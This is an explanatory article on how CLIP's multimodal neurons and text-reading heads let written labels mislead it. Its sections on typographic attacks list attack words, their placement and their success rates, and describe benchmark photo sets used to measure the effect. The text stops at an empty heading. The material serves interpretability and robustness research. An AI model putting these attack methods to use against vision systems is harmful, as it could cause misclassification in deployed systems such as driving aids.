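# Multimodal neurons, text-reading heads and typographic attacks in CLIP

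## How CLIP classifies images and how a written label misleads it

CLIP is a family of neural networks that match images with captions, released by OpenAI in January 2021. It classifies a photograph of a Granny Smith apple correctly, but if someone sticks a handwritten note reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP classifies the picture as an iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) presented this example two months after the release. OpenAI's post about the same work called the trick a typographic attack and noted that it needs "no more technology than pen and paper". A typographic attack places a misleading word, the attack word, in an image so that the model classifies the image by that word.

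Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, which nobody had set out to teach it. He proposed typographic attacks after the team found that CLIP was using text in images to classify them. "Reading" here means only that a written word in the picture changes the network's output in roughly the direction of that word's meaning. The way CLIP compares images with text partly explains why it can classify an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod.

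### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and pieces of text into vectors called embeddings. All the embeddings have the same number of dimensions and share one space, so the cosine of the angle between an image's embedding and a text's embedding can measure how similar they are. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

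Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe CLIP's training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries. They first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word, but it learned slowly. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image with its whole caption. This was about four times as efficient as predicting even an unordered list of the caption's words, measured by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

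Each training step takes a batch of *N* pairs, with *N* = 32,768. Write *u*ᵢ for the embedding of image *i* and *v*ⱼ for the embedding of text *j*, both scaled to length one, so that their dot product is the cosine similarity. Write *s* for the logit scale, a positive number that CLIP learns along with everything else. The contrastive loss is then

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

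The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image *i*, among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption *i*. Training lowers the loss by moving the embeddings of true pairs together and those of the *N*² − *N* false pairs apart. A model that assigned equal probability to every option would have a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4.

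The logit scale, *s*, matters a good deal for how CLIP classifies the apple. Cosines range from −1 to 1. With *s* = 1, even a perfect model that gave the right caption a similarity of 1 and every other caption −1 would assign the right one a probability of only about 0.02%, because the denominator also includes 32,767 wrong captions. Training therefore favours a large scale. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 and capped it at 100, since larger values made training unstable. At 100, a right caption gets half of the probability if its similarity is a little over 0.1 higher than that of every other caption. The encoders therefore learn to express distinctions as small differences in angle.

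The formula doesn't specify what in the image should produce the match. An encoder can bring a photograph of a shop front close to its caption by recognising the goods in the window or by reading the sign, and the loss falls either way. A later section draws on *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), among other sources, to examine how often web captions in the training data repeat the words in their images.

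### Choosing a class by its name

Once trained, CLIP can sort images into classes on which nobody has trained it, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes down the names of the classes, and the text encoder turns each into an embedding *v*. The image encoder turns the picture into *u*. A softmax, the same function as in the loss, converts the similarities into probabilities:

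$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{s\,u\cdot v_c}}{\sum_{k}e^{s\,u\cdot v_k}}$$

The best of the original CLIP models reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in this way, matching a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) still use cosine similarity with text labels to measure how well newer models withstand typographic attacks.

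Small shifts in similarity can change CLIP's answer from right to wrong. Consider an example with invented numbers, two classes and a logit scale of 100. Suppose the photograph of the bare apple has a similarity of 0.26 with the text "apple" and 0.24 with "iPod". Multiplying by 100 gives logits (scores before the softmax) of 26 and 24. Only their difference affects the probabilities, so "apple" gets 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 88%. If adding the note lowers the similarity with "apple" to 0.25 and raises the similarity with "iPod" to 0.28, the logits become 25 and 28, and "iPod" gets 1/(1 + e⁻³), about 95%.

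*Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for the machine-learning toolkit AutoGluon, runs a CLIP model on OpenAI's two photographs of an apple, one of which has a note reading "iPod" stuck to the fruit. The model chooses among six class names: Granny Smith, iPod, library, pizza, toaster and dough. Without the note, it gives Granny Smith 99.85% and iPod 0.13%. With the note, it gives Granny Smith 2.4% and iPod 97.6%. If the logit scale is 100, Granny Smith's similarity score is about 0.07 higher than iPod's without the note and about 0.04 lower with it.

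In this rerun, Granny Smith still gets about 500 times the probability of dough, the next class down, with the note in place. Without the note, the ratio was roughly 11,000 to one, so the note seems to have weakened the match with the apple but not removed it. The 97.6% for iPod does not mean that the fruit has vanished from the embedding, because the softmax shows only how well the offered names fit relative to one another, and it exaggerates small leads.

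Rohin Shah made a related point in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the paper. A classifier of this kind has to complete a caption with one name from a fixed list, and the list does not include the true description of the picture, an apple with a piece of paper on it that reads "iPod". Shah therefore cautioned against the claim that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod". To extend the invented example, suppose the user adds this longer description as a third option and its similarity is 0.31. It then takes about 95% of the probability, while the iPod falls to about 5% and the bare apple to a fraction of one per cent, although the image embedding has not changed. After the newsletter issue appeared, Gwern Branwen pointed Shah to a thread and a video in which better wording of the options greatly reduced the effect, and Shah accepted that CLIP does in some sense "know" about the apple and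 the paper. These informal demonstrations make it likely that the embedding of an attacked image represents both the object and the word, so that part of the error comes from the forced choice. The error still matters, because most uses of zero-shot classification involve such a list of names.

Wording matters for ordinary images too. Radford and colleagues found that a bare class name is often ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine) and that web captions are rarely a single word. Putting the name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. In text recognition tests, putting quotation marks around each candidate word helped. This suggests that the text encoder can distinguish, at least somewhat, between a thing and its written name, a distinction that a plain list of class names doesn't use.

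Written labels can also help CLIP classify images correctly. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort wrote out class names by hand and pasted the correct one onto each test image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This raised accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. So the "iPod" note misleads CLIP because the network uses written words as evidence about the caption, not because the note confuses it as random noise might. In images on the web, written words probably are usually good evidence about the caption.

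### The two image encoders

The text encoder embeds the class names, and these embeddings are the same whether or not there is a note on the apple. The error therefore arises in the image encoder. Radford and colleagues trained eight models, five with ResNet image encoders and three with vision transformers, and the evidence in the following sections comes from both designs.

A ResNet is a convolutional network. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter gives one unit, or neuron, that has an activation at every position of a coarse grid laid over the image. Early units tend to respond to edges and textures, while units in the last convolutional layer respond to much more abstract things. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in that last layer, which respond to a concept whether it is photographed, drawn or written as a name.

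The grid then has to become a single vector. CLIP's ResNets do this with attention pooling. The layer averages the activations over the grid, compares this average with each position, and derives a set of weights *A*ᵢ that add up to one. If *x*ᵢ is the vector of activations at position *i*, and *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ are learned matrices, the embedding (before scaling to length one) is, in the simplified form that *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives,

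$$y=W_o\sum_i A_i\,W_v\,x_i$$

A note that covers a tenth of the picture can supply far more than a tenth of the embedding if the pooling layer gives the note's positions large weights. For given weights, the embedding is a linear function of the activations, so each neuron pushes it in its own direction. A neuron that fires both for an object and for the object's written name pushes the embedding in the same direction in either case, so no later step can use that neuron alone to distinguish the object from its name.

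The vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches. ViT-L/14@336px, the model that Radford and colleagues found best, takes images 336 pixels wide and cuts them into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch becomes a vector called a patch token. The network adds one more vector, the class token, which doesn't represent any patch. A normalisation and a linear projection turn the class token's final value into the image embedding.

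Every layer of the transformer contains two kinds of component. An attention head selects information from some positions and copies it to another; for each position it computes weights over all positions and adds up what it takes from them in proportion. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, and its hidden units are also known as neurons. Neither kind overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its output to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. For the class token, with *a* for the output of head *h* in layer ℓ and *m* for the output of the MLP in that layer,

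$$z_{\text{final}}=z_{0}+\sum_{\ell}\Big(m_{\ell}+\sum_{h}a_{\ell,h}\Big)$$

This design makes the note's influence easier to trace. The class token starts with no information about the image, and MLPs cannot move information between positions. Whatever the patches under the word "iPod" contribute to the embedding must therefore pass through an attention head, and so must the contribution of any neuron that fires at one of those patches. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* follows this route from a neuron through the later heads to the output, and finds that the effect of any one neuron is significant for fewer than 2% of images. Neurons and heads in a vision transformer are successive stages of one path, so both can be studied to learn how the model reads text. The ResNet has attention only in its final pooling.

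### Same parts or separate parts

Ablation means replacing the output of a component, such as an attention head, with zero or with its average over many images, and then measuring how the model's behaviour changes. If ablating a head makes CLIP classify apples with misleading written labels as apples again, then that head's output was contributing to the error.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while keeping the model fixed. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the vectors' components can recover the information, though the model may not use it.

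If CLIP uses the same neurons and heads to recognise objects and read words, any repair that blocks the note on the apple will also make CLIP somewhat worse at recognising apples. If it has separate components for reading, someone could switch them off and leave the rest alone. There are early hints of both. Multimodal neurons appear to be shared, but *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also reports a handful of typographic neurons in the same layer, which respond to strings of letters such as "-ing" more than to any meaning. In vision transformers, earlier work traced the vulnerability to written labels to specialised heads in the later layers, which move information from the written word to the class token, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots.

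*Dyslexify* (2025) aims to find and suppress the components that let written labels mislead CLIP, without retraining the model. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that this method, which relies on attention weights, becomes noisier in deeper models, and proposes another. Whether CLIP recognises objects and reads text with the same components could depend on where in the network one looks. A few heads may specialise in carrying text, and what they carry may then end up in the same directions of the embedding as the sight of the object.

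## Recordings from single neurons

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* is the founding study of how single units in CLIP respond to written words. It covers the last convolutional layer of the image encoder, just before attention pooling, in four CLIP models with ResNet encoders. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in models of every size but concentrated on a mid-sized one, RN50x4, a scaled-up ResNet-50 with about 2,560 neurons in that layer. They also examined a version from earlier experiments that was trained to predict captions word by word. Its features seemed much the same, so the contrastive loss is probably not essential, and training on captioned images may be enough.

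In an artificial network, a program can easily read any neuron's exact activation for any image. The hard part is choosing which images to test, since nobody can try them all.

### Three ways to find out what excites a neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep those that excite the neuron most. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the first multimodal neuron, which responds to Spider-Man, by looking through such images. But things that appear together on the web also appear together in the top images. If most of a neuron's top images are film posters, a person looking at them can't tell whether the neuron responds to the face, the costume or the title.

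Feature visualization builds an image for the neuron instead. A program computes how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, changes the pixels a little to raise it, and repeats this many times. A neuron that responds to several kinds of image causes trouble here, because the program tends to draw them all on top of one another or to settle on one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. They collect images of the theme and train a linear probe on the network's lower layers to tell them from ordinary photographs. Write *g*(*x*) for the lower-layer activations on image *x*, *f* for the rest of the path up to the neuron, and *w* for the probe's weights. The program then maximises

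$$f(g(x))+w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term is the neuron's activation. The second rewards lower-layer activity that both belongs to the theme (a large entry in *w*) and raises the neuron's activation (a large entry in the gradient ∇*f*). The team also tried adding plain *w*ᵀ*g*(*x*), which rewards the theme whether or not the neuron responds to it, and got far worse images.

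The objective in the text version of this method favors text, so a legible word in the result hints at which words excite the neuron more than others, but it doesn't show that words excite the neuron strongly.

In the third method, the team tested that directly by rendering English words as images, feeding them to the network and noting which ones activated each neuron most. Each image contains only a word, so any response must come from the letters.

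The last layer as a whole seems to retain both the meaning of a written word and something of its spelling. Goh and colleagues took the activations of all its neurons for each of the same pictures and subtracted the average over 10,000 words. Without the subtraction, almost any two words look alike (one pair has a cosine similarity of 0.98), because both pictures consist mainly of black text on a white background. With it, the nearest neighbours of "Xbox" include "Nintendo", "PlayStation" and "console", which are close in meaning. The neighbours of "France" include "Paris" and "French", but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which look like spelling matches. Sums such as "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen" worked in some cases if the team first masked the neurons that respond to spelling.

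### What the neurons respond to

The Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in RN50x4, responds to photographs of spiders and of people in the costume. It also responds to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, spider-themed icons and pictures of the word "spider". The paper contrasts it with a neuron that detects people in Inception v1, an older image network. That neuron responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

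Goh and colleagues describe a colour-detecting neuron that responds to yellow things, to the written word "yellow", and to the words "banana" and "lemon". These words share no letter pattern that would explain the response, and black print on white contains no yellow. The neuron must therefore be responding to something about what the words mean, or at least to the words that appear near them in captions.

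According to OpenAI's post about the work, the finance neuron, number 1330, responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". It also responds to the words "price" and "cheap". Another neuron responds to waste containers and the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". For no obvious reason, it also responds to necklaces.

The team sorted selected neurons by hand into families, including regions of the world, people, emotions, religions, holidays, brands, art styles and fictional universes. They also made a rough count of region neurons in RN50x4 and found 64 (2.5%) for which the five words that excited them most were all geographic. This count misses neurons with less explicit top words, such as a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey", so the team estimated the true share at about 4%, or as much as 8% on a looser definition.

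To see how typical the clear cases were, Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense alone. The team could not interpret the remaining 6%. The interval accounts only for chance in which neurons were sampled, not for errors in judgment by the people who were proposing the interpretations. Interpretable is also a wider category than multimodal, so the 76% doesn't measure how many neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name.

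Some of the polysemantic neurons seem to result from the network's ability to read. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. In each case the neuron responds to more than the letters. The paper calls such concepts "conjoined" and suggests that the network may have confused the words early in training, though it doesn't rule out coincidence.

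#### The Trump neuron

A neuron's top images show only its most extreme responses, so Goh and colleagues studied a few neurons over their whole range of activations. They most thoroughly studied a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. They divided the neuron's range of activations into equal steps, sampled images from each step, and had a person label about 650 images without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and political slogans such as "Make America Great Again" on hats.

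The neuron also responded, more weakly, to people around Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. To compare people in similar settings, the team searched the web for photographs of public figures giving a speech at a microphone. The neuron's activation roughly followed how closely one would associate each person with Trump. The team compared the neuron to a landscape of associations in which Trump is the tallest peak.

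Some images, including pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags, pushed the neuron well below zero. Only four of the labelled images concerned black and gay rights, so the team collected ten more for each topic from an image search. These reliably gave values around three to six standard deviations below zero. The team measured these values before the ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero, so differences among them don't reach the embedding through this neuron.

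The labelled images show that when the neuron activates very strongly, the image is nearly always of Trump. As the paper notes, they don't show that nearly every picture of Trump activates the neuron strongly. Strong activations are also rare, because activations become roughly exponentially less frequent as their strength increases. Most of a neuron's activations are therefore weaker, at levels where it is less selective.

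The team labelled more than 400 images for a neuron that responds to part of Africa. Its strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols, while its much more common medium activations seem to be mostly about the ethnicity of the people pictured. Someone who saw only the top images would miss the connection to ethnicity. The neuron's label is also questionable, because the paper calls it the East Africa neuron, but the word that activates it most is apparently "Ghana", the name of a West African country.

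#### Neurons for letters

One of the typographic neurons in this layer detects "-ing". Its activation depends roughly on the Levenshtein distance between the string in the picture and "-ing", which is the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The neuron also responds to text in different font sizes and to rotated text, so it isn't matching one fixed shape. Goh and colleagues were surprised to find such neurons alongside ones for holidays and emotions, and suspect that the typographic neurons help the model represent text it can't fully read.

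A neuron for positive sentiment responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI had filtered the training data to be English. But OpenAI found no case where the model connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Arabic or Chinese writing activates the neuron for the corresponding region, but apparently none with a more specific meaning.

### From a neuron to a class score

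To change a classification, an active neuron has to affect the score of some class. Goh and colleagues examined this step with a sparse linear probe for ImageNet. It computes a score for class *c* from the activations *x*ₖ of the neurons,

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{ck}\,x_k$$

and "sparse" means that nearly all the weights *w* are zero. The team's probe used three neurons per class on average, so about 3,000 weights in place of the roughly 2.5 million that a full probe would have. It put the right class among its top five for 56.4% of images. That is poor for a modern classifier, but random guessing would manage 0.5%.

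With so few weights, a person can see which neurons support which classes. Two bird neurons support bald eagle, kite, magpie and other birds, and a string neuron supports violin, cello and banjo. The groups resemble the tree of categories that ImageNet is based on, though CLIP was not trained on that tree.

Suppose a written string raises the activation of one of these neurons, neuron *k*, by Δ. This raises the score of every class that uses the neuron by *w*ₖΔ, where *w*ₖ is that class's weight on the neuron. After a softmax, the odds of that class against any class that doesn't use the neuron are multiplied by e to the power of *w*ₖΔ. With invented numbers, a weight of 0.5 and a rise of 10 would multiply the odds by e⁵, or about 150. The effect is the same whether text or a pictured object causes the rise, which is how "$$$" could make the probe label a dog as a piggy bank. The team chose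 some of its attack strings by looking for neurons that respond to text, and the next section covers how well those attacks worked.

For CLIP's own zero-shot classification, Goh and colleagues use an approximation. If one ignores where in the image each activation occurs, the similarity between an image and a text is

$$\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

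where *x*_img is the vector of neuron activations, *x*_text is the text embedding and *W* is a fixed matrix. For a given text, the product *W x*_text is a list of weights, one per neuron, so the text in effect writes its own linear probe. When the text was a sentence about feeling jealous, the largest weights fell on neurons for success and grumpiness. For feeling bored, they fell on relaxation and grumpiness.

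The researchers call the approximation "somewhat extreme", and they checked it by experiment. For each emotion word they show, they ran a blank image through the encoder, artificially raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight, and confirmed that the word's score went up. This is better evidence than a recording because they changed only that neuron. But it covers only the last step, from the neuron to the score, which is close to linear by design. It doesn't show how much of the score on an ordinary photograph, or on one with a note in it, depends on that neuron.

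### The comparison with human neurons

The idea that a single neuron might stand for a familiar person dates from the 1960s. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin arrived at similar versions almost simultaneously, and such neurons became known as grandmother cells because Lettvin's example was a cell that responds to one's grandmother. The finding that Goh and colleagues had in mind is from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The recordings came from eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to locate the source of their seizures. This region includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

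In the first session, the patients saw about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. Later sessions showed three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response. The electrodes recorded 993 units, each either a single neuron or a small group that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and to the letters "Halle Berry". Another responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house, so it apparently responded to what the patient thought the building was.

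Responses to written names were uncommon. Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested names in 18 of their 21 sessions and found eight units that responded to a person and to that person's name but to no other name. These were 6% of the responsive units and under 1% of all units. Later experiments also tested other senses. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* reports one in the amygdala that fired for the picture and smell of a banana and for the word "banana".

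CLIP's neurons resemble these but differ from them in two ways. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) showed each stimulus 30 times, up from six in the earlier study, so that they could compare the responses statistically. They found that human neurons are nearly binary. A neuron tends to fire at full strength or stay at its baseline, and different pictures of a person usually produce indistinguishable responses. CLIP's Trump neuron, by contrast, responds in degrees, more strongly to Trump than to Pence.

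The other difference concerns names. When a neuron responded to both a picture and the written name of the same person, Rey and colleagues found that the responses differed significantly in strength in 35% of the pairs and in timing in 44%. For two pictures of the same person, the figures were 20% and 8%. So a single human neuron's response often still contains some information about whether the participant saw a face or read a name. The corresponding comparison for CLIP would be how strongly the apple and the word "apple" excite the same neuron. If the strengths differed reliably, a later step could at least partly tell the two apart, but lists of what excites a neuron most don't show whether they differ.

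Neuroscientists still disagree about what the human neurons encode. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, argue that they encode concepts and the associations a person has learned between them. Their example is a cell that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren, who like Mr. T played an opponent in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Other researchers have proposed that some of these cells respond to visual similarity between faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that this proposal relies on showing each picture only once and on a weak threshold for counting a response, although Quian Quiroga discovered these cells and so is not a neutral party. Visual similarity can't fully explain the CLIP neurons that respond to words, since the written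 word "spider" doesn't look like a spider.

In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether CLIP resembles the hippocampus. Using brain scans of five people looking at 50 images, they compared how much the brain's responses differed between each pair of images with how much the responses inside various networks differed. Networks trained on several kinds of data, such as images with text, matched the hippocampus better as a group than purely visual or purely linguistic ones. But CLIP alone did not do significantly better than an ordinary ResNet, which the researchers attributed to the small number of participants. Scans of this kind also can't pick out single neurons, so the result supports the comparison only loosely.

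Goh and colleagues were wary of taking the comparison too far. They did not call their units grandmother neurons, because the units also respond to associated things, and they thought that even "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into them. They prefer to think of the units as the visual counterpart of topic features in language models, which are active for words that tend to occur in the same contexts. This reading fits the evidence better, because a response to the word "cheap" is expected from a unit for the topic of money but not from one for the concept of a piggy bank. It also fits the training, which only requires the encoder to predict what a caption is likely to be about.

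Quian Quiroga and colleagues also gave three reasons for not concluding that one neuron stands for one thing: some units responded to more than one person, half an hour of testing covers a tiny share of possible pictures, and quickly finding a picture that excites a cell suggests that many others would too. The second reason is much weaker for CLIP, because researchers could run millions of images through the network. They found further responses this way, such as the waste-container neuron's response to necklaces.

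### What a selective neuron leaves open

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand a neuron after looking at its top images. It covered 767 units from nine networks, including a CLIP ResNet-50 and a CLIP vision transformer. Online workers saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new images would excite it more. With natural photographs as examples, people got about 80% right for all the networks, compared with 50% for guessing. The CLIP models did no better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

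In that version of the test, the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on the CLIP ResNet-50 and an ordinary ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activations, and accuracy fell sharply. With feature visualizations as examples, it fell almost to chance. People could understand a unit well on the easy test and still not understand it on a harder one. This weakens any interpretation that rests on top images alone. The labelled images for the Trump neuron are stronger evidence than the hundreds of neurons in the paper's gallery because they cover the full range.

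However, units in later layers of both CLIP models were clearly easier to interpret than units in earlier ones, which favours Goh and colleagues. This pattern was much weaker in models of the same design trained only on ImageNet. Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues drew their units from throughout the network, so the 80% may understate how well people can understand neurons in that last layer. The test also used images from ImageNet, which are mostly photographs of objects, so it is weak evidence about whether people can predict a neuron's response to writing.

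Looking at neurons one at a time also misses whatever the network represents in other ways. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, yet the team found no San Francisco neuron. Nor did the city seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city". OpenAI suggests that the information lies along a direction involving many neurons, or in some more complicated arrangement. Most of the people CLIP can recognise also have no neuron of their own, and the network represents them through combinations of neurons. If the word "iPod" works on such a combination, the attack would still succeed even though a search for an iPod neuron would find little. Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*, quotes Goh as saying only that the work is "maybe evidence" that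 such networks are less incomprehensible than people think.

The largest gap in the evidence is about causation, since a neuron can respond to a word without contributing much to the classification. OpenAI describes the "$$$" attack as forcing the finance neuron to fire, but adding the string to the image also changes the activity of many other neurons, so the attack's success doesn't show which neurons caused the misclassification. The sparse probe doesn't show this either, because it is restricted to three neurons per class and has to rely on them, while CLIP's own readout can use all 2,560.

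The missing experiment would add "$$$" to the photograph of a dog, set neuron 1330 to zero and check whether CLIP still labels the photograph a piggy bank. A comparable experiment has been done on a network that generates images, and Bau Lab's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, discuss it alongside the CLIP study. Switching off twenty units removed more than half of the tree pixels in the network's images. Switching on "door" units added extra doors, but only where a door made sense, not in the sky.

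Even that experiment would reveal little about how the word comes to activate the neuron. By the last convolutional layer, an image of a spider and the written word "spider" already excite the same unit. Earlier layers might process the two separately, with one set of units for letters and another for legs and webs, and combine them only at the end.

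## Tests on photographs with misleading labels

Goh and colleagues first attacked CLIP by labelling several common items with the handwritten names of other things. The labels often changed the classification. Chelsea Voss, who ran the tests, confirmed the effect with the zero-shot classifier and with linear probes. The team regarded these trials as a proof of concept. They couldn't measure how often such labels succeed from a few household objects, so they wrote a program that adds words to photographs from ImageNet.

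### Printed words on ImageNet photographs

The program prints the attack word on each photograph eight times, in the same font and at the same eight arbitrarily chosen places. In one example, the model was shown a photograph of a chihuahua and gave "chihuahua" a probability of 17.5%, with slightly lower probabilities for several other small dogs. When the photograph had "pizza" printed on it, the model gave "pizza" 83.7% and "chihuahua" 1.5%.

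The team found attack words in two ways. They looked through the neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to text, which led them to "trash", "meow" and "$$$". They also searched the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks, and found rifle, pizza, radio, iPod, shark and library. They tested the words on 1,000 photographs with RN50x4, the model whose neurons they had studied most. An attack succeeded if the target class became the most likely one, unless the model had already chosen it for the clean photograph. The results for four of the words were:

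| Attack word | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The attack's highest success rate in the paper was 97%, with around 7% of the pixels changed. The model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly when no word was added.

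The team selected these words because they looked promising, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. The three words found by looking at neurons ranged from 36.4% to 95.4%, so a neuron's response to a string seems to predict only weakly how well the string works as an attack. The result for "shark" may be modest because ImageNet has several classes of shark and only the great white counted.

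The success rates in the table come from a linear probe for ImageNet, not from comparisons with class names. It can't be the sparse probe from the previous section, because that one was far less accurate. A linear probe doesn't use the text encoder, so if "trash" makes it classify a photograph as a waste container, the word must be activating some of the units that the probe learned to associate with photographs of bins. This is better evidence for shared units than the apple example, where the note and the class name are the same word. But some of ImageNet's bins and iPods presumably have their names written on them, so the probe may have learned to rely partly on units that respond only to text.

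Goh and colleagues compared their attacks with adversarial patches, which are stickers with a pattern optimised to fool a network. They considered their success rates competitive with published results for patches, though the patches had been tested on a different model. Typographic attacks only work on models that respond to text, but the attacker doesn't need to write a program or have access to the model.

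Optimised changes to an image's pixels can override a written label. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort put the correct handwritten class name on a picture and then changed the picture's pixels imperceptibly, and CLIP misclassified it. According to the Alignment Newsletter, adding a second sticker restored the right answer, and one could keep alternating stickers and pixel changes, with the most recent change determining the classification.

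### The Stroop test

People are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. This is called the Stroop effect, after J. R. Stroop's 1935 study. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP such pictures and had it choose among colours. According to slides on *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the candidate captions had the form "my favorite word, written in the color _____". CLIP had a very high error rate when the word and ink disagreed. People can compensate for a harder task by taking longer, but CLIP does the same amount of computation for every picture, so any interference can only appear as errors.

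The captions in this test explicitly describe a written word, so the ambiguity of a bare class name can't explain the errors. This is evidence against the idea that better wording would always prevent CLIP's mistakes. The text encoder might still contribute to the errors if it represents "written in the color red" as little more than "red".

### Photographs of real notes

Later test sets contain photographs of objects with real written labels. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ones. Disentangling (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) has 180 photographs of 20 objects, but only eight attack words. PAINT, also from 2022, has 110 photographs of 89 objects, with 87 attack words. RTA-100, from 2023, has 1,000 photographs of 100 objects, with 100 attack words.

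SCAM contains 1,162 photographs covering 660 objects and 206 attack words. Nine people took the pictures on nine smartphones, in homes, shops and traffic. Each picture shows an object next to a single sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase on it. Some of the phrases, such as "no left turn", matter for driving.

Westerhoff and colleagues also made two altered copies of every photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving a blank note beside the object. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a digital font. If a model classifies the blank version correctly and the handwritten one incorrectly, the writing caused the error, because the object, lighting and note are the same in both.

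In this test, CLIP and similar models choose between the object's name and the attack word. RN50x4 chose the object for 98.2% of the photographs with blank notes and 32.9% of those with handwritten ones. Random guessing would get 50%, so the handwriting pushed the model toward the attack word, which it chose about two times in three. Across all 99 models of this type, object accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwriting and 36 with the digital font.

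Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text can reliably stand in for handwriting, which is useful because it takes almost no effort to add. Their figures mostly support this. Among models that got over 90% on the blank notes, about 95% of the handwritten attacks that worked also worked in the digital font. A smaller share of the successful digital attacks also worked in handwriting. On average, 154 photographs fooled a model only with the digital word, and 18 only with the handwritten one. A digital test therefore seems good for comparing attacks but tends to overstate how often a real note would succeed. The overstatement is large for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, whose object accuracy was 39.7% with handwriting and 20.2% with digital text.

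### Larger models are not reliably safer

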